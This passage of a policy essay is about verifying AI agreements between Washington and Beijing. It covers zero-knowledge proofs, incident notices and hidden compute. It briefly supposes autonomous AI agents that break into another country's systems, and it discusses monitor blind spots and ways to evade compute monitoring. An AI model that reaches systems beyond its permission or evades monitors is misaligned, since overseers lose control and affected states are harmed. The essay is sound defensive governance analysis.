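In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This example follows the steps of a protocol in the cryptography paper *CRT-Decomposed Σ-Protocols for CSIDH* (2026), with numbers small enough to check by hand. All results are remainders after division by 23. The prover publishes 13 and claims to know a secret $\sigma$, which is 7, for which $2^\sigma=13$. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so exponents are remainders after division by 11.

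1. The prover picks a random number $r$, say 4, and sends $T=2^4=16$.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends $c=0$ or $c=1$.
3. The prover replies with $z=r-c\sigma$, which is 4 if $c=0$ and 8 if $c=1$.
4. The verifier checks that $T=2^z\cdot 13^c$. For $c=0$, $2^4=16$. For $c=1$, $2^8\cdot 13=3\cdot 13=39$, which leaves 16.

A prover who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one result of the coin toss, and so fails each round half the time. The chance of such a prover passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. Anyone who could answer both versions of a round would have to know the secret, because subtracting one answer from the other gives the secret ($4-8=-4$, which equals 7 here).

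The verifier learns nothing about the secret from the exchange, because anyone could have forged the record of it. A forger can choose $c=1$ and $z=8$ first and then calculate that $T$ must be 16, which produces a record identical to the genuine one. The proof is convincing only because the verifier tossed the coin after seeing $T$. With numbers this small, an outsider could find the secret by trying all 11 possibilities, so real systems use enormous numbers.

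For AI, the statement becomes "I ran this program on this input and obtained this output", in the wording of *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026). The verifier can check such a proof in milliseconds even if the computation took hours. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) applies the idea to testing whether a text was likely in a model's training data. The method calculates a score and reveals only which side of a threshold it is on. The same approach could make a threshold statement about a dangerous capability much harder to fake.

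Such proofs still leak information, and the better papers list what they reveal. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a method for proving facts about training, the auditor sees the model's architecture but not its weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that a commercial service ran the model it claims, reveals the length of hidden reasoning, the dates of model updates and a log of outages, which are nearly the same clues Daley expects an analyst to exploit. The design withholds others, such as a running count of requests, and gives every proof container the same size. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) raises the question of what the public statement itself reveals about a secret system. A government that agrees to prove its model cannot do a particular thing, for example, shows its rival what it worries about.

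The proofs are also slow. In 2026 researchers could prove the output of Gemma 3, a small open model, at about 86 tokens a minute before spreading the work over several machines. Even a perfect proof would show only that the model got a certain score on a certain test, not that the testers had tried hard to get its best performance.

### Incident notices

An incident notice, unlike a capability report, has to reach the affected government before that government responds. Shoker and colleagues illustrate the danger of confusion about machines with the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 civilians. The ship's radar system eventually identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew had already accepted an earlier, wrong identification.

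The planned channel between Washington and Beijing could use a form with fixed fields. Agreed fields make notices quick to write, and they stop each side from reading meaning into the choice of topics. A plausible form would divide the information like this:

| Field | Use to the affected government | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Start time, and whether the agent is still active | Shows whether to shut systems down | How quickly the developer noticed |
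| Systems the agent reached | Allows repairs | What the sender knows about the recipient's networks |
| Whether a person ordered it | Separates an accident from an attack | Little, but the recipient can't verify it |
| Network addresses and file names | Lets the recipient check the notice against its own logs | Some of the developer's infrastructure |
| Which safeguard failed | Very little during the emergency | A weakness that spies could exploit |

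The last field belongs in the regulator's file. The network addresses are worth including despite the drawbacks, because they are the only part of the notice the recipient can confirm for itself. The developer could also deposit a hash of its full logs on the first day, so that investigators examining the logs months later could check that nobody had rewritten them.

Both governments also need to agree on what words such as "autonomous", "contained" and "serious" mean, or one may misread the other's silence. Shoker and colleagues thought that hotlines might depend on the two sides already sharing some view of the risks, and they suggested joint exercises to build that shared view.

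### Dividing one cyber result three ways

Suppose an American developer tests a model on 40 hardened targets. Washington and Beijing have agreed on two thresholds, at 10 and 20 successful break-ins. The model breaks into 14 targets, and its predecessor broke into seven. The developer could divide this result as follows.

| Document | Contents | What an analyst could infer from it alone |
|---|---|---|
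| Public statement | The model is between the two thresholds. An outside evaluator agrees. The release date and the general safeguards | The score is between 10 and 19. The developer has a model worth stealing |
| Regulator file | The score of 14, results by type of software, product names, the testers' methods, full records, known blind spots in the monitors | If stolen, which products to attack, how to improve a model's performance, and how to evade the monitors |
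| Notice to the rival government | The same rating, two weeks before release. Who will get access. Repairs for affected software that both countries use. A contact | When a release is coming, and which kinds of software the model can break into |

Unlike the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, the notice offers repairs to both countries at once. This would answer much of the complaint from IDC's analysts that Chinese defenders were excluded. It would also give up some secrecy, because every repair points to a flaw that attackers could use against anyone slow to update.

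An analyst learns much more by comparing releases. Suppose the developer publishes four ratings in a year: below the lower threshold in January, between the thresholds in April and July, and above the upper one in October. The October rating alone leaves 21 possible scores, from 20 to 40. But if the analyst assumes that the score rises by about the same amount each time, the January and April ratings set a minimum for that rise, and the April and July ratings set a maximum. The October score must then be between 20 and 28, which is nine possibilities. The analyst can also forecast that the next model will score between about 24 and 37, even though the developer never published a score.

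The analyst can learn more from the other documents. If notice comes five days before release for some models and 40 days for others, the analyst may conclude that the developer was most worried about the models with the longer waits. A growing list of repairs shows which kinds of software each new model has learned to attack. The theft of a single regulator file would do the most damage, because its exact score and test instructions would make every earlier and later rating easier to interpret.

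The developer could avoid some of this by publishing ratings on fixed dates even when nothing had changed, always sending the notice two weeks ahead, and passing repairs to the software makers without saying which model had found the flaws. The trend in the ratings would still be visible, because a rating that hid it would be useless as a warning. The rival also has to take the rating partly on trust, since the public version of the model may refuse the requests needed to check the rating.

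### Hidden activity, imperfect measures and politics

All these designs concern declared activity. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task, which includes accounting for all the work in known data centres and looking for hidden ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that, if nobody tried to hide them, monitors could mostly find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a measure based on a common AI chip. With active concealment, monitors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, a site of 100,000 would draw about 140 megawatts. If each chip managed 40% of $10^{15}$ operations per second, the site would perform about $3\times10^{26}$ operations in 90 days, three times the threshold for California's law.

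Governments could partly close this gap by tracking chips from the factories that make them. There are few such factories, and according to *How to Catch a GPU*, that is likely to remain true for some years. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. These older methods need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

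Computing power is also an imperfect proxy for capability. Daley points out that more efficient methods could produce a forbidden capability from a permitted run, and that letting a finished model reason for longer can add abilities without a new training run. Timing is another problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the comparison with nuclear inspection is limited partly because a copied model can't be counted and locked away like uranium. Detecting a violation only after training may therefore be too late, so Daley wants the records to arrive during the run.

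The remaining disagreement is about how much doubt to accept. In the worked example, a monitor that misses more than half of all cheating can still support a deal when openness does little harm. A legislator who opposes the treaty would say that the same monitor usually fails. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, gives the example of tests in large underground cavities, which muffle the shock. This method of evasion was real, but opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it was. He recommends agreeing on the assumptions before testing a monitoring system, disclosing who paid for the work, having others repeat it, and not publishing a guide to evasion.

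The Group of Scientific Experts shows how rivals can do some of this before they agree on a treaty. It met in Geneva from 1976 and spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect underground explosions, including trials in which countries exchanged earthquake data. When diplomats were ready to negotiate, they did not have to argue from scratch about what seismographs could detect. The group's concepts went into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. Vaynman notes that member states understand that system's instruments well, partly because the treaty's organisation practises inspections with them. The treaty has still not entered into force, because several governments that must ratify it have not done so.

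Daley thinks an AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles, and could start with national or unofficial exercises without waiting for a treaty. Friendly countries have made a start, with the Korean and Singaporean safety institutes finishing a joint test in January 2026 of whether AI agents leak sensitive data (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). AI might also speed up the engineering. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* predicts that AI will make it much easier to write provably secure software, which will then let states verify each other's limits without exposing details.

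American and Chinese specialists could run an early exercise without a frontier model. Both sides could build the same small cluster, hide an undeclared training run in one set of trials and a planted secret in another, and count how often each team found them. That would measure detection and leakage with the same equipment, and neither government would have to open a real laboratory.
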